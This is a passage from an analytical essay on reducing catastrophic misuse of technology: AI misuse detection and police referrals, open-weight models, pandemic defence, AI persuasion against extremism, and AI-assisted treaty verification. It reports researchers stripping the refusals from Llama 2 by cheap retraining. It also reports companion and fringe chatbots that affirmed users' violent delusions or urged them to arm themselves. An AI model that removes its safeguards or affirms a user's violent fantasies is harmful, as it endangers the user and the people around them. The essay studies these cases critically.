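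Propaganda is also easier to catch than preparation for a single attack. Propagandists need a model day after day, and investigators can try to trace what they publish back to an account. Someone preparing an attack might ask a few questions about one technical problem and never return.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a Canadian user whose chats described gun violence. Employees debated whether to contact the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), but only banned the account. Canadian police alleged that in February 2026 the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

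The software had picked out the right person, but the decision not to go to the police is harder to judge. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before doing so. The user also got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

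By the time of the letter, the company had relaxed its criteria for referring accounts and no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary said that under the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

New criteria apply to old cases only if someone reopens them. According to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026), the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that the company did not specifically confirm that it would apply its new standards retroactively.

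*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing the company in California for failing to warn the police. If the allegation about the global affairs team is true, the recommendations were blocked because the company was concerned for its reputation, and better software would not fix that.

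OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so this is roughly one referral for every four million users. The company says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it has not said how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing particular figures in it.

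In one of the two cases OpenAI cites, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released under court supervision with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that investigators received his questions without ChatGPT's answers. The referral may have saved a child's life, but it also put someone in custody based on conversations that a private company had selected.

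Companies decide for themselves when to report such threats, but American law requires them to report child abuse material they find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that restricting who can use AI does not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist prefers openness to more police reporting. A lower reporting threshold would catch more attackers but also expose more people who are only angry, ill or writing fiction. Some of them might stop using the services where anybody could notice they needed help.

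OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and may pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a conversation, like banning a user, has a drawback for prevention, because the company learns nothing more from that conversation.

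A gunman doesn't need AI, so in Tumbler Ridge the chats were at most a warning. A model's refusal to help could do much more against an amateur who needs that help to make a pathogen, and it would work even if nobody guessed the person's intentions.

### When anyone can download the model

All of this depends on users' messages passing through the company's computers. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer can't read the conversations, ban the user or take the model back. Training the model to refuse gives little protection, because users can retrain it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

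The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. If the gap is six months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available without supervision about six months later. The leading companies can therefore delay access to that ability by refusing to provide it, which is valuable if somebody uses the time to stockpile masks or repair software.

Developers can lengthen the delay by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with text relevant to biological weapons, and their small models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining designed to restore the knowledge. But the models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method also protects the world only if every developer of a capable open-weight model adopts it, and states and companies find that kind of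 coordination difficult.

Physical checks still work as open-weight models spread. A downloaded model might explain how to build a virus, but the user still has to obtain the DNA. As expert advice becomes easier to get in private, preventing misuse depends more on the suppliers of materials.

Several weak checks can together make a strong barrier. Suppose that 8,200 people want to make a pathogen, and that DNA screening, staff vetting and AI monitoring each stop 90 per cent of those who reach them. If the checks fail independently, only one person in a thousand gets past all three, or about eight people. But a virologist with a respectable job has already passed the vetting, has good reasons to order DNA, and may not need help from AI. If 1 per cent of the 8,200 are in that position, 82 insiders get through, ten times as many as the outsiders, so making the checks stricter for outsiders would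 hardly change the total.

### The case for defence

Checks are meant to keep dangerous tools away from dangerous people. Better defences would limit the damage, on the assumption that some attackers will get the tools anyway. If the defences succeeded, states could go on quarrelling and citizens could remain unwatched, but this semi-anarchic default condition would no longer threaten civilization.

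The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that dangerous inventions can have antidotes. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. The urn contains vaccines as well as viruses, and slower progress delays both. Tabarrok gives the example of a technology that lets small groups alter a planet's atmosphere. It threatens humanity until people live on several planets, so if it tends to come before space settlement, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. He thinks the relative cost of attack and defence matters most. If a virus costs an attacker $5 per infection, the defence might need to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents.

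Critics reply that inventing a defence doesn't get it to the people who need it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. A defence has to work nearly everywhere, all the time, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. But vastly more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which gives defenders an advantage.

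Tabarrok claims that every weapon has an antidote, which he defines as something powerful and cheap enough to counter the weapon if both appear together. He accepts that he can't prove this. Under his definition, the claim comes close to saying that no technology leaves the world permanently vulnerable, which is the point in dispute.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, rather than waiting for them to arrive. His examples include cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways to check claims online. The idea resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Bostrom also wants tools for detecting secret weapons programmes, and those tools would mostly strengthen states.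 Although Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralized defence, in 2025 he added a centralized fallback in case defence proved too slow for superintelligent AI. Large AI computers would run only while international bodies approved them every week.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience over restriction. They say that limiting powerful AI to a few companies is hard to enforce, concentrates power, and leaves society vulnerable if the limits fail. They also doubt that a model can reliably recognize misuse, since a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. They think the fraud is better stopped later, for example by the recipient's email filter.

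Their argument is strong for fraud, where society can absorb some failures and learn from them. It is weaker for a pathogen that kills billions, since nobody gets to improve the defences after the first failure. Restriction and resilience can also support each other. A six-month delay before a dangerous ability becomes freely available is more useful if society spends it preparing.

Software offers the best evidence that defenders can make use of attackers' tools. Fuzzing bombards a program with strange inputs until something breaks, and hackers can use it to find ways in. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on widely used free software, and by 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 security flaws. Developers can test a program before releasing it and remove a flaw for every future user. Current AI models are far better than fuzzers at finding flaws, which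 helps whichever side searches first.

### How good would a defence against a pandemic have to be?

A defence against a pandemic doesn't have to be perfect. If each infected person would infect R others on average, an outbreak shrinks once defences block more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of those infections.

| Disease | Approximate R | Share of infections to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 2 | 50 per cent |
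| Covid-19, original strain | 3 | 67 per cent |
| Measles | 15 | 93 per cent |

These figures are far below the 99.9 per cent of plotters that the surveillance system caught in the earlier example. Suppose eight attackers each infect 1,000 people with a new virus, and the defences are just good enough that every ten patients infect only nine others. Each outbreak would reach about 10,000 people before dying out, and the eight together would infect about 80,000. Many could die, but civilization would not be in danger.

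Such defences are hard to put in place early enough. Scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but Britain did not authorize the first fully tested one until December. Governments and vaccine developers now hope to shorten this process to 100 days. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, a single case would grow to more than the world's population in that time.

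People therefore need defences already in place that slow the spread at once. Good reusable masks could protect essential workers, and filters or germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could clean the air in buildings. Routine genetic testing of sewage might reveal a new virus before many people became ill. Unlike DNA screening, all of these work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet. But countries would have to pay for them even in years without an outbreak, and air filters do little against a disease that spreads by touch or through water.

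### Can attackers keep the advantage?

Bostrom answers the case for defence by arguing that some threats may favour the attacker permanently, "even at technological maturity". He suggests nuclear weapons as a possible example. More than 80 years after Hiroshima, nobody knows how to protect a city reliably from a nuclear explosion. In the easy nukes world, the most obvious defence would be to abandon cities.

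That case counts against the idea that every weapon has an antidote, although it depends on physics that turned out to be false. It doesn't show whether any real invention will be both that destructive and that easy.

Defences can also make relations between states more dangerous. A country with a good missile shield might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. Masks and air filters are less provocative, though a state that had secretly protected its own population might be more willing to use a biological weapon.

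For known threats, researchers could measure much of what is in dispute. Trials in schools and offices could show whether filters and lamps cut infections by the half or two thirds in the table, at a price poor countries could afford. Repeated test orders could show whether DNA companies are getting better at catching disguised sequences. Laboratory trials could compare novices who have an unrestricted open-weight model with novices who have only the internet. In software, researchers could compare how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw with how long most users take to install the fix.

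If attackers stay ahead in these tests, the cause could be a delay that defenders can shorten or a physical limit that they can't change. Money and practice can speed up a slow vaccine programme, but they can't reduce the energy that a nuclear bomb releases. A lead that comes from a physical limit would support Bostrom's reply, and governments would then have to prevent the attack itself. These tests can't cover weapons that nobody has invented yet.

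## Could AI persuade would-be destroyers out of it?

Surveillance and narrower checks are meant to stop people who already want to attack. AI might also reduce the number of such people by talking some of them out of it. Bostrom doubts this would help much against a Type-1 vulnerability, since he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

### Why halving the number might hardly matter

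The estimate rests on Bostrom's assumption that the number of attackers needed for devastation, k, is about equally likely to fall in each power of ten. If r people would use the weapon, devastation follows when k is no larger than r. The probability of devastation is therefore log r / log K, where K is the largest value k could take.

Halving r subtracts log 2 from the numerator of that fraction, so the risk falls by a proportion of log 2 / log r, whatever K is. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, r is 8,200 and the risk falls by about 8 per cent. The reduction is 10 per cent for a residual of a thousand people and 5 per cent for a residual of a million, which matches Bostrom's range. Persuading 99 out of every 100 people in a residual of 8,200 would only about halve the risk, because log 100 is about half of log 8,200.

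Bostrom illustrates the uncertainty with a weapon that might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 15 per cent of humanity, his threshold for devastation, would take about 1,230 attackers with the weakest version, 123 with the next, and then 13, two and one. Any of the five versions would devastate a world with 8,200 willing attackers, and halving that number to 4,100 would not prevent it. If the number fell to 82, only the three strongest versions would still cause devastation.

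### When halving the number halves the risk

This calculation assumes that everyone willing to attack succeeds, but most real attackers fail. If one success is enough to cause catastrophe and attempts are independent, the risk depends on the expected number of successes, which halves when the number of people still willing to attack halves.

| Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving the residual | Cut in risk |
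|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 | 9.5 per cent | 4.9 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 1 | 63 per cent | 39 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 8.2 | 99.97 per cent | 98.3 per cent | 2 per cent |

The last row uses the earlier example of 8,200 attackers who each succeed one time in a thousand. Righetti's estimate for an engineered epidemic, a 0.15 per cent chance per year, is lower than anything in the table. Dissuading half of the people who would try to start one should cut that chance to about 0.075 per cent.

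Persuasion therefore helps most while attacks are rare and unreliable, and least once a weapon has made mass killing easy. Bostrom's figure applies to a world where someone has already invented a weapon that lets an average person kill at least a million people. Someone who thinks such a weapon is unlikely, and expects the danger to come from a few attackers who usually fail, should value persuasion much more than Bostrom does.

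Both calculations also assume that persuasion works equally well on everyone in the residual. The benefit is smaller if persuasion mostly wins over half-hearted people who would have given up anyway, and could be larger if it wins over the few with the skill to succeed.

### What deradicalization has achieved

Ćirković recommends deradicalization as a way to shrink the residual without re-engineering human nature or building tools that a tyrant could use. Governments and charities have tried it for decades, but they have little proof that it prevents violence.

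Exit programmes help people leave violent movements, usually through counselling, a mentor, and help with housing or work. Few evaluations compare participants with similar people who got no help. One of the better evaluations, by David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues in 2018, studied former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Those who went through a full rehabilitation programme became less extreme over a year than those who got a minimal version. But the army had already destroyed their movement, so they had little to go back to.

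Low reoffending rates do not show that deradicalization programmes work. Only about 3 per cent of the terrorist prisoners released in England and Wales between 2013 and 2019 were convicted of another terrorist offence. With a rate that low, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a programme that halved it, and only about 200 such prisoners were released in those seven years. Some participants also pretend to have changed. Usman Khan had taken part in two British deradicalization programmes before he killed two people at a prisoner-education event in London in 2019.

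Counter-messaging tries to weaken extremist propaganda with videos, stories or arguments. A 2020 systematic review by Sarah Carthy and colleagues found that it slightly reduced some risk factors, such as hostility towards other groups, but found no clear effect on people's intention to act violently. Another approach is case management, in which officials assess someone and arrange support suited to them. A 2024 review by James Lewis and colleagues found no rigorous studies of its effectiveness.

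Britain's Prevent programme is a large example of case management. Teachers, police officers and others refer people they fear are being drawn into terrorism. Prevent received about 6,900 referrals in the year to March 2024 and accepted about 500 of those people into Channel, its voluntary support scheme.

Prevent received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana between 2019 and 2021, when he was 13 and 14. It closed the case each time, largely because he had no clear ideology, so he never reached Channel. In July 2024, aged 17, he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. He had also made the poison ricin. A government review found that officials had closed his case too early. The case shows that a programme built around ideologies can miss someone who simply wants to kill, and Bostrom's residual includes such people. It doesn't show whether a mentor could have changed his mind,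 because Prevent never gave him one.

### What AI dialogues can change

Human mentors are scarce, and none knows the evidence on every subject an extremist might raise. AI models have neither limitation. The experiments that made researchers take AI persuasion seriously were about conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought facts could do little to change belief in these theories, because believers at some level want to believe them.

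Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested that view in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, argued against that evidence, as MIT Sloan describes. Belief fell by 20 per cent on average across 2,190 Americans, and the effect lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers found 99 per cent of a sample of the model's claims to be true, according to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

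*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 people, that removed possible causes one at a time to find out why this worked. In one, a dialogue with GPT-5.2 lowered people's belief in their theory by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, against 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated. About 23 per cent of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false ended up thinking the opposite. In the other, belief fell by 10.9 points after a normal dialogue but only 3.8 when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a modest one.

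People don't have to trust machines for these dialogues to work. In a 2025 experiment with 955 people, the dialogues reduced belief in conspiracies whether or not participants knew they were talking to an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report the closest test on extremist views in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. A dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat, and about half of the change remained a month later. Among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view of Jews, favourability rose by 7.3 points. But the dialogues worked less well on the most conspiratorial and antisemitic participants.

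Changing a belief may also leave attitudes to violence unchanged. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Dialogues with a language model cut belief in conspiracy theories about the shootings by about 7 points. In the Kirk experiment, they had no effect on support for political violence, perhaps because hardly any participants supported it to begin with.

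There is more evidence on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, and over a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point.

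AI can also change what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But giving a little money to a children's charity is very different from abandoning a plan to kill. Results also depend on the format of the conversation. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 Americans, cautions against treating AI dialogue as a "silver bullet" even for ordinary political hostility.

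### Would violent people talk?

These experiments had roughly 90,000 participants in total. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the chance that any of them took part is only about 9 per cent. Nearly all the participants were also paid volunteers, whereas someone planning an attack would have to agree to talk without pay. Blasiak (2026) says in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* that reaching people who rarely appear in offline prevention work is a persistent challenge.

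Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the real problem in *Taming toxic talk*. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted insults, threats or other toxic comments to talk to a chatbot. About 12 per cent responded, and 893 people took part. Some conversations went surprisingly well, and 21 per cent of participants reflected on their behaviour to some degree. But the researchers detected no reduction in participants' toxic posts over the following month compared with a control group. People with a more hostile record were less likely to have a good conversation. The chatbots dated from 2023 and 2024, so current models might do better, but only with people who accept the invitation.

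Suppose 12 per cent of an 8,200-strong residual agreed to talk, and 23 per cent of those changed their minds, as in the GPT-5.2 experiment. About 230 people, just under 3 per cent, would leave the residual. Where attacks are few and unreliable, the risk would fall by about the same share. On Bostrom's assumptions about an easy weapon, it would fall by about 0.3 per cent. Both estimates are probably too high, since would-be mass killers are likely harder to reach and persuade than Reddit users and conspiracy believers.

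Whether AI could talk someone out of an attack also depends heavily on their motive. The man who murdered 51 people in Christchurch in 2019 and the man who murdered ten in Buffalo in 2022 both believed that a plot was replacing white people. An AI model can argue against that belief because it is a false claim about the world. Somebody who wants revenge, or who hates everyone, may have made no factual mistake for the model to correct.

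People are easier to reach if they are already talking to a chatbot. In 2025 a man who thought it wrong to bring people into the world bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He had used an AI chat program while preparing the attack. A model that noticed his state of mind could have tried to argue with him or steer him towards help.

Some models already attempt this. For *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan sent antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant prompts to ten chatbots and graded about 1,800 replies. More than half of the replies from mainstream models challenged or redirected the user, but only Claude consistently both calmed the conversation and recognized the wider signs of radicalization. The paper recommends that companies connect such users with human help as well as refusing requests and closing accounts. This is a good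 argument against ending every conversation about violence (OpenAI plans to end some). But the users were researchers following a script, so the test can't show whether a calming reply would have stopped anybody.

### Chatbots that push the other way

In the same test, about one in 30 replies from mainstream systems carried a high risk of contributing to radicalization. Companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, did worse than general-purpose ones. Average risk rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that after ten exchanges about harm that feminism supposedly does to men, the companion Nomi said it would no longer defend feminism. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, did far worse, with 162 of its 180 replies rated high-risk. In one conversation about migrants and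 crime, it told the user to buy guns and form a patrol of "trusted White men".

A chatbot can encourage violence without any ideology, simply by agreeing with the user. Dukić and colleagues describe the man who set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle in 2021. During a long relationship with a "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika, he came to believe that she was an angelic being guiding his destiny. The chatbot did not explicitly advocate terrorism, but it kept affirming his fantasy. In 2025 a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs. These cases don't show how often chatbots cause violence, because some of these people might have become violent anyway, and nobody counts the people a chatbot calmed down.

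Violent groups already operate recruitment bots, according to specialists interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026). The specialists also described supportive chatbots that encouraged users to go through with attacks, even though nobody had built them to radicalize people.

Truth doesn't give the defenders a reliable advantage either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, did about as well in both directions.

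The researchers found that instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote the theories by about two thirds, and that a later conversation correcting the false claims more than reversed their effect. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. But a recruiter would choose a model that doesn't refuse, and would not arrange a correction afterwards. In the 2025 political experiments, extra training for persuasion made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a group would not need the best AI to persuade recruits.

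If chatbots drew one more person in a million into the residual of would-be destroyers, they would double it from 8,200 people. Bostrom's logarithm applies to increases too, so if an easy weapon already existed, this doubling would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent. Where attacks are rare and usually fail, it would nearly double the risk. Radicalizing chatbots are therefore most dangerous under the same conditions that make persuasion most useful.

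### Improving everybody

Since nobody can list the members of the residual, a government might try to change the whole population. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defended a version of this idea in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral instincts evolved in small groups, where one person could not harm many others, and that people still care mostly about those close to them and about the near future. Modern technology gives people with these instincts the power to kill millions. In addition to ordinary moral education, they therefore want research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or other biological methods that would strengthen altruism and a sense of justice.

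No known drug does this reliably. Oxytocin, a hormone that early experiments linked to trust, seems to make people favour their own group, which could worsen some conflicts. Voluntary enhancement would also miss the people who most need it. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that a safe method should probably be compulsory because those people would be least inclined to take it.

Making many people slightly more benevolent might still help indirectly. Bostrom notes that society might then settle into more cooperative habits that make strong governance easier to achieve. This wouldn't require reaching the last few thousand would-be destroyers, but it would mainly help with conflicts between states and shared problems such as emissions.

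The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little value. Persson and Savulescu replied with a thought experiment about a "God Machine", which reads everyone's mind and intervenes only when somebody is about to decide to commit a grave wrong such as murder, leaving everyone else free to choose. But whoever programmed the machine would decide which intentions counted as grave wrongs, and the people whose minds it changed might never know.

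Persuasion by AI is milder, because people can argue back or leave. It is easiest to defend when the model states its purpose and makes only true claims. The conspiracy experiments suggest that neither condition makes it much less effective at correcting false beliefs. But a government might not accept those limits. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also made their claims less accurate, so officials who cared only about results would have a reason to tolerate falsehoods.

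A government that aimed its campaign at everyone would also have to try to influence the opinions of 8.2 billion people, almost all of them harmless, to reach 8,200 would-be destroyers. It could use the same system to win an election or discredit its critics. Targeting only dangerous people would avoid this, but the government would first have to find them, which would bring back the false alarms and intrusion of mass surveillance.

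## Could AI help states make and keep agreements?

A government that could stop every crime on its own territory could still attack another country. The danger in a safe first strike is the government's own decision to attack, which its police would not prevent. Domestic policing is also not enough to solve shared problems such as emissions. Bostrom points out that perfect surveillance would let a state enforce any environmental rule it chose, but enough states would still have to adopt one.

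Bostrom thinks effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike "trivial" to solve. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary. It might keep a few weapons of its own in case someone secretly rebuilt theirs. No such authority exists, so an agreement between rival powers lasts only while each thinks it worth keeping. AI could help by making it easier to detect breaches or reach deals.

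### When does it pay to comply?

Suppose a government is considering secretly breaking a treaty. If nobody notices, it gains g. If others catch it, it loses L, perhaps through sanctions or because its rivals stop complying too. If the probability of detection is p, the breach is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average. Complying is better when this value is negative, which happens when p is greater than g / (g + L).

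| Gain from an undetected breach | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| One ninth of the penalty | 10 per cent |
| Equal to the penalty | 50 per cent |
| Nine times the penalty | 90 per cent |
| 99 times the penalty | 99 per cent |

Modest inspections can therefore protect a treaty that nobody is very tempted to break, but a treaty on a decisive weapon needs almost perfect inspections. False accusations make compliance less rewarding, so inspectors must catch a larger share of breaches to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accused one compliant state in ten, and the penalty was the same as for a real breach, the 50 per cent requirement in the table would rise to 55 per cent.

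The formula fails if a state can win outright by breaking the agreement, because a state that has disarmed its rivals, or built an AI system that lets it dominate them, has no penalty to fear. Other states have to find such a project early enough to stop it. Suppose a secret weapon takes a year to build, other states need three months to respond, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding the project in any month. The inspectors then have nine months in which to find it and an 87 per cent chance of doing so. If AI helps the cheating state finish in four months, they have one month and a 20 per cent chance.

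### Catching breaches

In 2021 Decker Eveleth, an American researcher, found more than 100 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert by searching commercial satellite pictures. AI could search every new picture of the planet this way and compare what it finds with customs records, shipping movements and electricity use. A state breaking an agreement would then have to hide the building, the purchases and the power supply. Three independent methods that each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach would together have a 66 per cent chance.

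Some weapons would still be hard to detect. A vaccine factory and a biological weapons factory can look alike from above and buy the same equipment. A state that cheated could also use AI to test its plan against likely detection methods or to produce convincing false records.

Inspectors inside the building would learn much more, but governments often refuse to let them in for fear of losing secrets, as the United States did with biological inspections in 2001. To get around this problem for nuclear warheads, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014 firing neutrons through a warhead at detectors that its owner had secretly preloaded with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would make. A genuine warhead fills in the pattern and leaves a uniform reading, from which inspectors learn nothing about the design, while a fake leaves visible differences. The inspectors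 choose at random which detectors to use on which warhead, so the owner can't prepare a special set for a fake.

An AI inspector might do something similar for a laboratory. Two governments could build a model together and run it on a sealed computer at the site. It would read the notebooks and purchase records, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then erase what it had read. This could meet the American objection about secrets. But each government would need to be sure the other had not trained the model to ignore certain evidence, and the host could still give it forged notebooks. A verdict without the supporting records would also be weak evidence to present to other countries. The treaty would have to specify in advance what happens after a verdict of "not compliant", such as a visit by human inspectors.

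### Faster deals and automatic penalties

The research group Forethought thinks near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold one another to account. Speed would be useful because, as Bostrom notes, by the time one reluctant country is ready to join a treaty, another may have changed its mind. AI could draft treaties in every language overnight and search the drafts for loopholes. It would help less with disputes like the one over access to materials in the biological weapons talks, where the negotiators understand one another but want different things.

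AI could also act as a confidential mediator. Each government would tell the AI the worst terms it could accept, and the AI would reveal only whether a deal existed. One of Forethought's readers argues that trusted neutrality matters more than speed because it would make possible deals that nobody now attempts. Neutrality would be hard to establish between great powers, because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. Governments would also have a reason to overstate the terms they need. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain, no bargaining procedure can always find it unless someone outside subsidizes the trade. That limit applies to an AI mediator too, however capable it is.

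Software could carry out some promises automatically. A state might deposit money abroad, to be paid to the other parties if agreed sensors detected a breach. Or AI chips might stop working unless every party renewed the chips' licence, much as in Buterin's proposal for weekly approvals. Nobody would then have to decide to impose a penalty during a crisis. But a government can unplug or rebuild machines on its own territory, so its promise is most credible when the deposit is somewhere it can't reach. Automatic penalties also leave no time to check whether a sensor was faulty, which would be very dangerous if the penalty involved weapons.

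### Bargaining for millions of people

Type-2b problems involve far too many people for ordinary negotiation. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal that left both better off. In practice they have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them, and these transaction costs usually prevent the deal. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes giving everyone an AI agent to do this work. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

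In one of his examples, a child has asthma, so the family's agent charges diesel trucks a high fee to enter their street. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents lower the fee to clear the way for her. When a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price.

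Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs and imagines agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a more cautious chapter on the economics of such agents, also predicts dramatically lower costs but says the results depend on how capable the agents are, what the task is, and whether the agents can work across different companies' platforms.

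The gains from an agreement could far exceed its cost. In Bostrom's example, civilization is devastated if half the world's people take an action that saves each of them 1 per cent of their income. If they have average incomes, paying them to stop would cost 0.5 per cent of world output a year. Devastation would reduce output by more than 50 per cent, so the deal would be worth at least 100 times its price.

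Yet easier bargaining might not produce an agreement. My neighbour and I both benefit from a stable climate whether or not we pay, and one person's payment makes almost no difference, so an agent that served its owner faithfully would often advise letting others pay. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson showed in 2000 that this can prevent Coase's solution from working even without transaction costs, because people can choose not to take part. Agents could sign contracts that take effect only if enough others sign, but anyone who stays out still benefits without paying. If the contract requires everyone to sign, any one person can hold out for a very large payment.

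Krier suggests two rules for dealing with holdouts. People who named absurdly high prices could be taxed regularly on those prices, and a group that blocked a project could be required to compensate those who lost out as a result. Both rules need somebody with the power to impose them. Krier accepts this, and says that courts must enforce the agents' contracts and that rulers can always break their own promises because nobody above them can enforce a contract.

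The bargain also depends on who starts with which rights. Polluters must pay if people have a right to clean air, but if people have a right to pollute, the victims must pay them to stop, and some people might threaten to pollute just to get paid. Poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the money. Krier would start from existing law and let democracies change it, but the world has no legislature to decide how much each country may emit. A reader's comment on the essay on the Cosmos Institute website adds that people with more powerful agents could cheat those with weaker ones. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for the poor, which would reduce this gap but not eliminate it.

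Krier does not offer the scheme as protection from mass killers. Nobody can bargain with someone who wants to release a pathogen, and he leaves any "recipe for ruin" to the state. He says agents might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states. So the proposal seems most useful inside a country, where a government that has already decided to have a climate policy could use it to make that policy cheaper and fairer.

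### Limits on AI as a test case

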